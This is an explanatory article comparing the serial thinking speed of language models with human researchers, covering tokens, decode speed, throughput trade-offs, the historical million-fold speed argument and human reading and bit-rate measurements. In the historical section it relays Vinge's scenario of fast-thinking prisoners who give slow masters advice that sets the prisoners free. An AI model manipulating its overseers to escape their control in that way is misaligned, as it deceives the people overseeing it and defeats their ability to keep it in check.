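# How fast AI systems think compared with human researchers

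## What serial thinking speed means

Serial thinking speed is how quickly one AI system completes a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. It is usually compared with the speed of a single human researcher working on the same problem. It matters mostly because, if AI systems take over designing better AI systems, the pace of progress will depend partly on how long each one takes to think through a problem. Published comparisons range from AI being about as fast as humans to a million times faster, and much of that range comes from people measuring different things.

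### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

The AI systems discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They read and write text in tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in English. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare words are split into several. In *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four ("fl", "ug", "el" and "horn"). The ratio of tokens to words differs between languages, and two models may split the same sentence differently, so tokens per second can be converted only roughly into words per second.

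The model converts each token into a list of numbers and transforms these lists by arithmetic. The arithmetic uses fixed numbers called parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. The parameters are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. It produces a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one of those tokens, so a forward pass ordinarily yields one new token.

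*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, provides two examples of model size. The larger, V4-Pro, has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller, V4-Flash, has 43 layers and 284 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer holds many alternative blocks of parameters and sends each token through only a few of them. V4-Pro therefore uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion.

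A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter (one multiplication and one addition), or roughly 100 billion operations per V4-Pro token. Chips can do most of the arithmetic within a layer at the same time, but they must finish each layer before starting the next, and finish the last layer before starting the next token. To generate a chain of 10,000 tokens, V4-Pro therefore has to run 610,000 layers one after another.

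### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Running a model has two phases, which go at very different speeds. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the prompt (the user's question and anything sent with it). It can work on all the prompt's tokens together because they are already available. In the second, called decode, the model writes its output. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, call this phase inherently sequential because each step generates one token.

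The reason lies in the loop that Gschwind, in *AI: It's All About Inference Now*, describes: the software appends each new token to the text so far, and the longer text becomes the input for the next step. Token 501 depends on which token came out as number 500. The machine does not have to redo all its earlier work at every step, because it keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache. It still has to run every layer again for the new token. (Some models, called diffusion models, generate many tokens at once and then refine them, but they are the exception for text.)

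In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, Huang (2026) measured both phases on a server with four AMD accelerators. Handling a single request, the server read a prompt of about 8,000 tokens at roughly 7,000 tokens per second, which took just over a second. In decode, it wrote at 89 tokens per second, so writing 8,000 tokens would take a minute and a half. Thinking happens in decode, so any figure for "tokens processed" that mixes the two phases can make a system look far faster at thinking than it is.

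Most leading models are now reasoning models, which generate a long working-out before the answer. *What is reasoning* gives the example of gpt-oss, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. Its working-out is ordinary text in a scratchpad, and special markers separate it from the final answer. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, this hidden text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Developers can ask for more or less of it through a "reasoning effort" setting, whose highest level is "max". Some models also reason between actions, for example after running a program and before changing its code.

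At 50 tokens per second, a model takes 400 seconds to produce 20,000 tokens of reasoning, so the user waits nearly seven minutes for the first word of an answer that may be two sentences long. Measuring how fast such a model thinks requires counting these reasoning tokens, even though the user never sees them.

### Serial speed and throughput

Suppose a server handles 100 users at once and gives each of them 50 tokens per second. Its total throughput is 5,000 tokens per second, but no single chain of thought runs faster than 50 tokens per second, which is the token rate. A user whose problem takes 30,000 tokens in a row waits ten minutes. A second identical server would let another 100 people work at the same time but would not shorten that user's wait.

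The two quantities also pull against each other. Operators put many requests through the same forward pass because this makes better use of expensive chips, but a fuller pass takes longer, and everyone in it waits. Huang's measurements on the AMD server show how much:

| Requests at once | Total output, tokens per second | Output per request, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 89 |
| 4 | 187 | 47 |
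| 16 | 598 | 37 |
| 64 | 1,327 | 21 |

Going from one request to 64 raised throughput fifteenfold and cut the speed of each chain to less than a quarter of what it had been. The model and the machine did not change, so neither has a single speed.

The serial speed a user gets is largely a commercial decision. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, treats serial speed as something an operator gets by accepting a higher cost per token. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), which reports on a hardware benchmark from Artificial Analysis, uses three service levels for DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on the speeds that providers offer, of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for each agent (a model working through a task on its own). The benchmark measures how many agents a system can support at each level. According to Artificial Analysis'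 *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the throughput figures include input tokens, even those that the server reuses from earlier steps, so dividing total throughput by the number of agents would overstate how fast each one thinks.

Throughput can substitute for serial speed on some problems but not others. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. More processors help with an easy puzzle because many blanks can be filled in independently. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so extra processors go unused. A hundred easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, yet be solved much sooner in parallel.

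Liu and colleagues take their formal version from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A problem counts as parallel if a circuit can solve inputs of size N in a number of successive steps that grows no faster than a power of log N, with a width that grows no faster than a power of N. Problems outside this class are "inherently serial". Liu and colleagues assume, as is widely believed, that these include some problems with otherwise practical algorithms. A standard model has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass has a fixed number of steps however wide the layers are. Writing out a chain of thought gets around this limit because each new token adds another pass.

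Liu and colleagues place mathematical question answering among the inherently serial problems. They concede that this describes the worst case, since many instances have shortcuts and an approximate answer may be good enough. Research surely includes both serial and parallel work. A laboratory can try a hundred ideas at once. But if the fifth lemma of a proof needs the fourth, a hundred copies of a model will produce a hundred attempts at the proof, each taking as long as it would with one copy.

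### Operation speed, token rate and task speed

"How fast an AI thinks" can mean at least three things. Operation speed is how fast a circuit switches, which is on the order of a billion cycles per second for the processors that run language models. Token rate is how many tokens per second the model generates in one chain of reasoning. Task speed is how quickly the system solves a problem.

A processor's clock ticks millions of times for each token a model generates. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates the speed of a typical model with about 100 layers and two successive matrix multiplications in each. A multiplication that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, so 200 in a row take 20 milliseconds, which gives 50 tokens per second. At a billion cycles per second, that is about 20 million cycles per token. The estimate used Nvidia's A100, which is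 now an old chip, and some systems reach 180 tokens per second. Even at that speed, each token takes more than five million cycles.

A model that writes tokens faster doesn't always finish a task sooner. For example, a model that writes 100 tokens per second and needs 40,000 tokens to solve a problem takes 400 seconds, while one that writes 50 per second and needs only 10,000 takes 200 seconds. Agents also spend time waiting for their tools. In its coding benchmark, Artificial Analysis simulates pauses of up to five seconds after each tool call, with a median of about one second, which is long enough for a model running at 50 tokens per second to write 50 tokens. The wait can last days when an agent runs an experiment that trains a new model.

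### From token rate to speed-up

One relation connects these quantities for the thinking part of a task:

*effective speed-up = (AI token rate ÷ human token equivalent) × (tokens a human would need ÷ tokens the AI needs)*

The human token equivalent is a human rate of speech, reading, writing or thought, converted into tokens per second. The time a task takes is the number of tokens divided by the rate, and the speed-up is human time divided by AI time for work of the same quality.

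Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* provides figures for an example. It assumes that people think at 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is 30,000 an hour and a little over eight per second. It also estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. If GPT-5 ran at 50 tokens per second, the first factor would be 6. The second factor is between 0.3 and 0.03, because the model used far more tokens than the 30,000 assumed for the person. The product is therefore between 1.8 and 0.18, so GPT-5 would take between 33 minutes and about five and a half hours to finish the hour's task, despite producing tokens six times as fast as the person.

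The assumed speed of human thought cancels out of this calculation. Epoch AI's 30,000 tokens are one hour multiplied by that speed, so doubling it would halve the first factor and double the second. The human token equivalent therefore doesn't affect the result when someone has timed people on the task, but it matters a great deal when a comparison uses only the first factor. *What will GPT-2030 look like* made such a comparison in April 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 370 words per minute against 380 for human thought, and concluded that the model was about as fast as a person. That conclusion holds for whole problems only if both need the same number of words. The essay warns that speed may come without matching quality, and suggests thinking of a future system as a "sped-up worker" with an unfamiliar mix of skills.

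Every term in the relation is open to dispute. The AI token rate was 89 or 21 on Huang's server depending on the load, and it is unclear whether to use the rate customers get today or the rate a laboratory could afford for its own most urgent research. The human token equivalent depends on the activity chosen, and some thought involves no words, which also means nobody can directly count the tokens a human would need. Epoch AI is unsure how many human tokens equal one GPT-5 token, and notes that the ratio varies with the task. In translation, for example, the model uses far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

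Software counts the tokens that the AI uses, but the number it needs changes with the effort setting and spans a factor of ten in Epoch AI's estimate. The count should also include only the tokens in the longest chain of dependent steps. Ten attempts of 10,000 tokens each, run at once, use 100,000 tokens but take only as long as one attempt.

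## The argument that machines would think a million times faster

The idea that machines will think a million times faster than people is decades older than language models. It comes from comparing nerve cells, which fire at most a few hundred to a thousand times per second, with transistors, which can switch billions of times per second. Several of the writers usually associated with the idea used the number to describe what physics permits rather than what anyone would build, and others used it for something other than the speed of thought.

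### Where the number comes from

The best-known early statement of the "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, and he thought their pulse rate would eventually exceed the brain's by a factor of "say a million". He used this ratio to discuss machine design and did not convert it into a speed of thought. Because the brain has billions of neurons working at the same time, far more parallel activity than in any computer of the 1960s, Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too, even with a million-fold advantage in pulse rate. He allowed that a machine with reliable components might need fewer operations than the brain uses.

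Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, predicted explosive progress without needing fast thinkers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled two quantities: *c*, the size of the computer science community including artificial researchers, and *x*, the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, and *R* is yearly spending on the artificial researchers:

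*dc/dt = R·x*

*d(ln x)/dt = A·c*

In the first equation, a given budget adds more researchers as computing gets cheaper, and in the second, having more researchers makes the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Together, the equations make *c* infinite after 4.62 years if *R* is 1 and after 11.11 years if *R* is 0.1. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and concluded only that there would be at least a hundredfold growth in 11 years. He thought a community that size might produce as many upheavals in one year as the previous century had, from relativity to the digital computer. This is a gain in throughput, which the model allows even if every researcher thinks at human speed.

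The roboticist Hans Moravec's best-known estimates are about total computing power, not thinking speed. At a 1992 workshop that Vernor Vinge describes in the essay discussed below, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years. A machine with the same total computing power as the brain could still be slower or faster than a person at any single chain of thought.

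In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, concluded that brainlike electronic devices would work about a million times faster than brains. He compared synapses with electronic switches, and nerve signals with signals in wires. Comparing only synapses and switches gave a ratio of about 100 million, but Drexler used the lower figure because signals also have to travel between the switches. He called the whole comparison crude.

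In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think, "say", one million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with advice that happened to set them free. Ten of those years would feel like about five minutes to the masters.

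Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the right picture of a superhuman machine. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed. At a million times normal speed, a thousand years of dog life would pass in under nine hours, but Vinge saw little reason to expect any human insight to result. Comparing thinking speeds is therefore useful only when both minds are capable of the task. Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, but he did not specify how fast it would think.

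In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) argued that physics allows a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so a human mind sped up that much would live through a subjective year in about 31 seconds. Yudkowsky was describing a human mind on faster hardware, and he did not predict that the first AI systems would run at that speed.

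The now-common term "speed superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His simplest example is an emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. The definition doesn't include a figure for how much faster, but elsewhere Bostrom compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times per second, with processors that run at about two billion cycles per second, ten million times as many.

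### The argument in premises

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. Neurons fire at up to a few hundred times per second.
2. Electronic circuits switch billions of times per second.
3. A mind runs as fast as its parts do.
4. So a machine mind could think about a million times faster than a human one.

The first two premises are ordinary textbook facts. Macmillan's *5.2 Neural Communication*, part of a psychology textbook, gives milliseconds as the natural unit for brain activity and nanoseconds for computers, and puts the fastest nerve impulse at a three-millionth of the speed of electricity in a wire. But the ratio depends heavily on which neuron one picks. Comparing a neuron that fires a thousand times per second with a computer that runs a billion cycles per second gives a ratio of a million. More typical rates of 1 to 100 firings per second give ratios from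 ten million to a billion. The comparison is therefore uncertain by a factor of a thousand, even before considering how these rates relate to the speed of thinking.

The third premise carries the argument, and it holds exactly in one case. If a circuit goes through the same steps in the same order, and each step takes a millionth of the time, the whole takes a millionth of the time. That is why emulations appear so often in this literature: a faithful copy of a brain would, by assumption, take the brain's own steps. A machine that works differently may need more steps in a row, or fewer, and then the ratio becomes

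*speed ratio = (speed of machine parts ÷ speed of brain parts) × (successive steps the brain needs ÷ successive steps the machine needs)*

The number of steps the brain takes is hard to determine, but Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, cited an estimate that a single concept lasts about a quarter of a second in the mind. A neuron takes about a millisecond to operate, so he supposed that a nerve impulse could travel around a closed loop 100 or 200 times while the concept lasted. At that speed, at most 250 neuron operations can occur in a row in a quarter of a second. The machine's number of steps depends on how a chip runs a language model.

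### From the clock cycle to the token

Ege Erdil, who later wrote the analysis of inference costs for Epoch AI, examined this argument in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. His example is the Nvidia A100, which runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second. The chip completes almost nothing useful in one cycle, which lasts 0.7 nanoseconds. It needs about 30 cycles to read from its nearest cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) and 200 to 350 cycles to read from the next one. Because of these waits and the overhead of starting each operation, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles.

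A multiplication that small leaves most of the chip idle, so Erdil bases his estimate of 50 tokens per second on the 100 microseconds that an efficient multiplication takes. His count of 200 multiplications per token assumes a favourable design that runs the two halves of each layer in parallel. These halves are attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward part, which processes each token separately. The standard design runs them one after the other, which roughly doubles the number of serial operations.

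With Good's 250 neuron operations for the brain and the chip's 20 million or so cycles per token, the formula gives

*1,000,000 × 250 ÷ 20,000,000 = 12.5*

The machine's parts are a million times faster than neurons, but it uses 80,000 times as many cycles to produce a token as the brain uses neuron operations to hold a concept. Dividing the first number by the second leaves the machine 12.5 times faster. This is not a measurement, because a token and a concept are different things and Good's quarter of a second was a rough estimate. But it shows how a million-fold advantage in parts can shrink to something like a factor of ten.

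One commenter on the post pointed out that the same objection applies to the brain, because a single neuron firing is not a unit of useful thought either. Erdil agreed and said this was a reason to stop using the comparison. Another commenter suggested that fast parts still matter because a machine with parts ten times as fast can make up for a bad algorithm by taking ten times as many steps in the same time. That seems right, and it fits the calculation above, in which the extra steps use up nearly all of the machine's speed advantage.

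Erdil offered the figure of 50 tokens per second to explain why nobody had seen companies serve language models much faster, but specialized chips have since passed 1,000. His own numbers help explain how. He allowed 100 microseconds per multiplication so that the chip would be used efficiently. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens per second. A large model's multiplications are much too big to run that fast on one A100, so the operator would have to divide them among many chips, which adds delays of its own. Erdil's method of counting the operations that have to happen one after another and asking how long each takes is still valid.

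Erdil's second argument is weaker. He put the brain's computing power at about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, roughly that of one Nvidia H100, the successor to the A100. A forward pass of a leading model took between 10^11 and 10^12 operations, so the brain had enough capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of 2024 thought faster than people, and recommended comparing total computation instead of serial speed.

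A commenter replied that an operation count for a chip measures what a user can get out of it, whereas the count for a brain estimates what happens inside it. Even if simulating a brain takes 10^15 operations per second, some other process might produce the same thoughts with far fewer. Erdil answered that the same is true of language models: better software may one day run something as good as GPT-4 at a tenth of the cost, but people still have good reason to care what GPT-4 costs today. This answer supports using operation counts to measure resources, but not to measure serial speed.

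### A circuit for every connection

An engineer who works on AI accelerators, the chips that run these models, replied in the thread. He accepted Erdil's account of current machines but argued that it reflects how they share hardware. In a brain, every connection between neurons has its own physical wiring. A graphics processor has far fewer arithmetic units than the model has parameters, so it reuses them.

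The engineer estimated how much hardware a computer built like the brain would need. From the H100's clock rate of 1,755 megahertz and its advertised arithmetic speed, he calculated that the chip has about 564,000 multiply-accumulate units (circuits that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total). Giving each parameter of a 175-billion-parameter model its own unit would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. If the brain runs at one or two kilohertz, this hardware could run a neural network one to two million times faster than the brain does.

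Erdil objected that signals take time to cross a large chip. He considered a machine with 10^15 units, which may be closer to what a human-level mind would need. On a single chip, these would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a clock signal for the whole chip could tick at most about 300,000 times per second. That is 300 times the brain's rate, far short of a million times. He added that the layers have to run in order, however many circuits there are.

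The engineer answered that nobody would build one giant chip with one clock, and proposed thousands of chips with optical links between them, each group handling a single layer. In his example, a person reacts to something in 300 milliseconds, during which the signal passes through 187 layers of neurons. If an artificial layer takes ten clock cycles, the machine has to run at about 6.25 gigahertz to react a million times faster, which is more than three times the H100's clock rate. At the H100's rate, it would react in about a microsecond, some 280,000 times faster than the person. Erdil called the proposal speculative, and it is, since the ten cycles per layer were an assumption and nobody has built such a machine. But the exchange moved the dispute from clock rates to the length of the path a signal has to travel.

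Another commenter reached a similar conclusion from the mathematics of matrix multiplication. Each number in the result is a sum of *N* products. With enough circuits, a machine can compute all the products at once and then add them in pairs. Each round of addition halves the number of terms, so the sum takes about log₂ *N* rounds, or 14 if *N* is 16,384. Two hundred matrix multiplications would then take about 3,000 successive steps per token, compared with 20 million cycles on Erdil's A100. At a billion steps per second, the machine would produce more than 300,000 tokens per second. This calculation ignores the wires and everything a model does between multiplications, so the figure is idealized. With Good's figures, the formula makes even this ideal machine only about 80,000 times as fast as the brain, short of the claimed million.

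A third defence of the argument was based on heat output. A desktop processor gives off around 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain about 0.01, so engineers can put 100,000 times as much power into a given volume as the brain uses. In chip design, more power usually allows a faster clock, at least up to about five gigahertz. The commenter inferred that brain-like computations would run many orders of magnitude faster in silicon if someone found a way to lay them out so that the extra power went into speed.

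### Faster at whatever it can do

Other replies argued from experience rather than hardware. One commenter said that whenever people have managed to get AI to do a task at all, the AI has done it far faster than a human.

Erdil answered that "far faster" can mean very different amounts. By his estimate, a language model producing 50 tokens per second wrote about 20 times as fast as a person types, while a computer multiplies 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times as fast as a person. A rule that covers both cases can't be used to predict which one research will resemble.

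He also offered a counterexample from chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, about as strong as the world champion Garry Kasparov, needed a supercomputer. Programs on home computers were weaker, and could match the best humans only with orders of magnitude more time than their opponents had. People said that home computers could not yet beat the best players, not that they played superhuman chess slowly. Erdil thought the supposed rule was close to a tautology, because people count a task as done only once the machine does it well at a reasonable speed.

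His opponent denied this and brought up correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move. Extra time for both sides would have favored the human, because humans searched fewer lines than the programs of that era and chose them better. That is true, but it doesn't answer Erdil's example, in which only the machine gets more time. Erdil accepted a more modest version of the rule, that once machines approach human level at a task, the computation they need for it falls quickly, so they are capable but slow for only a short time.

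Erdil's main answer to the whole thread, which lay behind this exchange, was that serial speed trades off against quality. A developer can make a model faster by giving it fewer layers, but its output gets worse. GPT-3.5 produced each token sooner than GPT-4, yet Erdil would have called GPT-4 the faster thinker on a difficult task. This is the same point as Vinge's dog, made with actual products. If only speed counted, a program that prints random tokens would beat every model, and a pocket calculator would think faster than GPT-4.

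To get around the difficulty, one commenter suggested comparing speeds only on the harder tasks that both people and AI can do. On that basis, language models in 2024 were already 10 to 100 times faster than people. If later models could do research on their own, the commenter expected a similar advantage there, unless they needed so much searching that it cancelled the gain. Another commenter expected future AI to do everything involved in founding a company, from reading up on tax law to redesigning a prototype, 10 to 100 times faster than a person, not counting time spent waiting for others. Erdil did not rule this out, but he thought it would result from better software or more total computation and have nothing to do with the ratio between clock cycles and neuron firings.

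### What could be built and what anyone expects

Almost everyone in the thread who defended the million-fold speed-up argued only that it was possible. The engineer who described dedicated circuits thought the industry could build his machine with 2024 technology but would not, because the same silicon earns far more when many users share it. He also saw little use for such speed at the time, because a model working alone went badly wrong within minutes. The commenter who used the logarithm expected a speed-up of 10 to 100 times first, after which the faster researchers would carry out a long hardware project to reach a million.

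The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a similar distinction in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025). The essay starts from a demonstration by the chip company Cerebras, in which a 70-billion-parameter model ran at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a programming task in about 1.5 seconds. Gwern lists ten ways to go faster. Some change the task or the model, for example by using a programming language that takes fewer tokens, shortening the reasoning, or merging several layers into one. Others change the hardware, for example by cooling chips so well that they can run at much higher clock rates, or by building one model's parameters into a circuit. Gwern guesses that the task might take 10 milliseconds with all ten combined.

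The guess amounts to a further 150-fold speed-up, and nobody has tested the changes in combination. Several of them, such as removing parts of the model, would also be subject to Erdil's trade-off. Gwern proposes to recover the lost quality by running ten copies at once and picking the best answer, which works for problems where a good answer is easy to recognize. Gwern is firm only that no law of nature limits thought to human speed, and doubts there is much demand for the extra speed, since hardly anyone needs a complicated program in 10 milliseconds rather than 50.

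Among the classic authors, the economist Robin Hanson came closest to forecasting the speeds people would actually use. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated human minds in which the typical emulation runs at about a thousand times human speed. Hanson was working out which speeds would be economical, and his answer is a thousandth of the million-fold figure from the component argument.

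## Human speech, reading, writing and thought measured in tokens

Comparing a language model's speed with a person's requires a human rate in tokens per second. Researchers have measured how fast people read, speak and type, and those rates are easy to convert. Thinking is much harder to time, and estimates of its speed range from a few to 10,000 tokens per second.

### Reading, speaking and writing

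The best evidence is on silent reading. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute and fiction at 260. Fiction goes faster because its words are shorter. At three-quarters of a word per token, the conversion is

*238 words per minute ÷ 60 ÷ 0.75 = 5.3 tokens per second*

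Dividing words per minute by 45 gives tokens per second. Reading aloud is slower than silent reading, at 183 words per minute, and Brysbaert concluded that earlier estimates of reading speed had been too high. Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* gives a range of 175 to 300 words per minute for most adults. The fastest speed at which researchers have confirmed comprehension is at most 800 words per minute, or about 18 tokens per second. Readers in the experiment behind that figure saw the words one after another in the same spot, so they did not have to move their eyes.

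Zheng and Meister (2024) use a speech rate of 160 words per minute in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the recommended pace for narrating an instructional presentation in English. *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites several studies in which people still understood faster speech well, at up to 275 words per minute. That is close to the speed of silent reading, so listening and reading speeds may both depend on how fast people can make sense of sentences.

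Typing is slower still. Researchers in Finland analyzed 136 million keystrokes by 168,000 volunteers, who averaged 51 words per minute, according to Zimmer (2024) in the New York Times. A small fraction reached 120 or more.

People produce finished work far more slowly than any of these rates, because they also plan, check and delete. A writer who completes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day produces about 1,333 tokens in 28,800 seconds, or 0.046 tokens per second. A programmer who completes 100 lines of code in a day, at roughly ten tokens per line, produces 0.035 tokens per second. Both examples are assumptions, not measurements, and real output varies enormously between people and projects.

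| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reading, fiction | 260 | 5.8 | Brysbaert |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | Brysbaert |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 4.1 | Brysbaert |
| Narration | 160 | 3.6 | Guideline cited by Zheng and Meister |
| Fast typing | 120 | 2.7 | Finnish study, in Zimmer |
| Average typing | 51 | 1.1 | Finnish study, in Zimmer |
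| Finished prose | 2.1 | 0.046 | Assumed 1,000 words a day |
| Finished code | n/a | 0.035 | Assumed 100 lines a day |

The gap between these rates and a machine's depends on which machine speed is used. Human reading corresponds to prefill, and Huang's AMD server processed its prompt at about 7,000 tokens per second, some 1,300 times as fast as Brysbaert's readers. Typing corresponds to decode, which the same server did at 89 tokens per second, about 80 times the average typist's speed. People often divide a model's writing speed by a human reading speed, which here gives 17. That ratio is useful for judging whether text will appear faster than users can read it, but it does not compare two speeds of thought.

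### Bits per second

Words per minute can't measure speed at tasks that don't use words, such as solving a Rubik's cube, so psychologists have borrowed the bit from information theory. A bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes an early example from 1952, in which Hick varied the number of options people had to choose between. Their reaction time rose linearly with the logarithm of that number, so each additional bit took about the same additional time.

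Coupé and colleagues (2019) measured speech in 17 languages in bits per second by multiplying the information in each syllable by the number of syllables per second. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, an announcement from the French national research organisation CNRS, explains the method in plain terms. A syllable carries between 5 bits, equivalent to a choice among 32 possible syllables, and 8 bits, a choice among 256. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable talk faster, so every language comes out near 39 bits per second. That rate requires almost eight syllables per second at 5 bits per syllable, and about five at 8 bits.

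Zheng and Meister estimated a lower rate for human behaviour in general, about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a typist copying a text at 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing one of them takes about 10 bits.

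Zheng and Meister then looked at activities that aren't limited by finger speed. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds. It could have been in any of about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. The champion of a contest in memorizing binary digits took in 4.9 bits per second over five minutes, and a record holder at memorizing a shuffled deck of cards took in 17.7 bits per second. To estimate the speed of thought, they used the game of Twenty Questions. If the guesser regularly wins, the other player must have chosen from about a million possible items (2^20) within a few seconds, which is 10 bits per second or less.

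The figure of about 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for simple choices to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects, and it includes Coupé's 39 for speech. But the method they applied to a typist would give only 13 for someone speaking at 160 words per minute. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) helps to reconcile the two speech figures, citing 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and an estimate by Bergey and DeDeo of about 13 for the words. The lower number is probably better for comparisons with language models, because a listener following a sentence can predict much of each coming syllable.

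At one bit per character and four characters per token, a token of English carries about 4 bits. Ten bits per second is therefore 2.5 tokens per second, the speedcuber's inspection rate is about 3, and the card champion's memorization rate is 4.4. So these feats of perception and memory run at about the speed of talking, even though they involve no sentences. By the same conversion, a model writing 50 tokens per second produces 200 bits per second, 20 times Zheng and Meister's figure for people.

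They also argue that people can follow only one train of thought at a time. When two tasks compete, the second has to wait, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the brain's capacity and its output would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. A person's total output is therefore about the same as the speed of a single chain of thought, while the total on Huang's server with 64 requests running was more than 60 times the speed of any one chain.

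### Objections to the ten bits

One objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover when they trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But Sauerbrei accepted the figure for conscious tasks and memories, calling the argument "pretty airtight".

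In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics tries to estimate the missing part. Paradromics develops brain implants, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Angle takes 14 major groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second. Each position takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to specify, which makes about 465 bits per second for posture alone. But this assumes that every joint moves independently and that all positions are equally likely at every moment, whereas a walking person's next posture is very easy to predict from the last one. Zheng and Meister warn against the same shortcut in typing, where counting the keys on the keyboard greatly overstates the information in a keystroke.

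Angle's other argument is more persuasive. He imagines a game in which a player sees a picture of a cat or a dog and throws a basketball into the left or right hoop. The choice conveys one bit per picture, but the player also has to recognize an unfamiliar animal in a cluttered scene and control a difficult throw. Zheng and Meister assign that work to an "outer brain" and the choice to an "inner brain". Angle replies that the two are not clearly divided anatomically, and that the feedback between senses and muscles is part of conscious experience.

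Much of this disagreement is about what to count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) defines the rate as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove per second. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. This definition excludes the player's balance and the details of the throw. It also excludes any thought that does not affect the outcome, which is a more serious problem for measuring research.

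### Inner speech

A language model reasons by writing text to itself, and the closest human activity is inner speech, or talking silently in one's head. If inner speech were much faster than ordinary speech, the estimate of human thinking speed in tokens would have to be higher.

Talking to oneself in full sentences seems to be only a little faster than speaking aloud. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, found that inner speech was faster and attributed the difference to the time needed to move the lips and tongue. However, their participants timed themselves, and they acknowledged that those timings still had to be checked against physical measurements. Kuwamizu, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, had people count for 45 seconds, silently or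 aloud. In simple counting, they reached an average of 46.9 silently and 45.2 aloud, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. With phrases such as "one cat, two cats", silent counting was 13% faster (33.6 against 29.7). When participants counted in steps of two, three or four, the averages were again nearly equal, at 100.4 and 101.7. Kuwamizu and colleagues note that counting on instruction is a very limited kind of inner speech, but it is the kind whose speed researchers can check.

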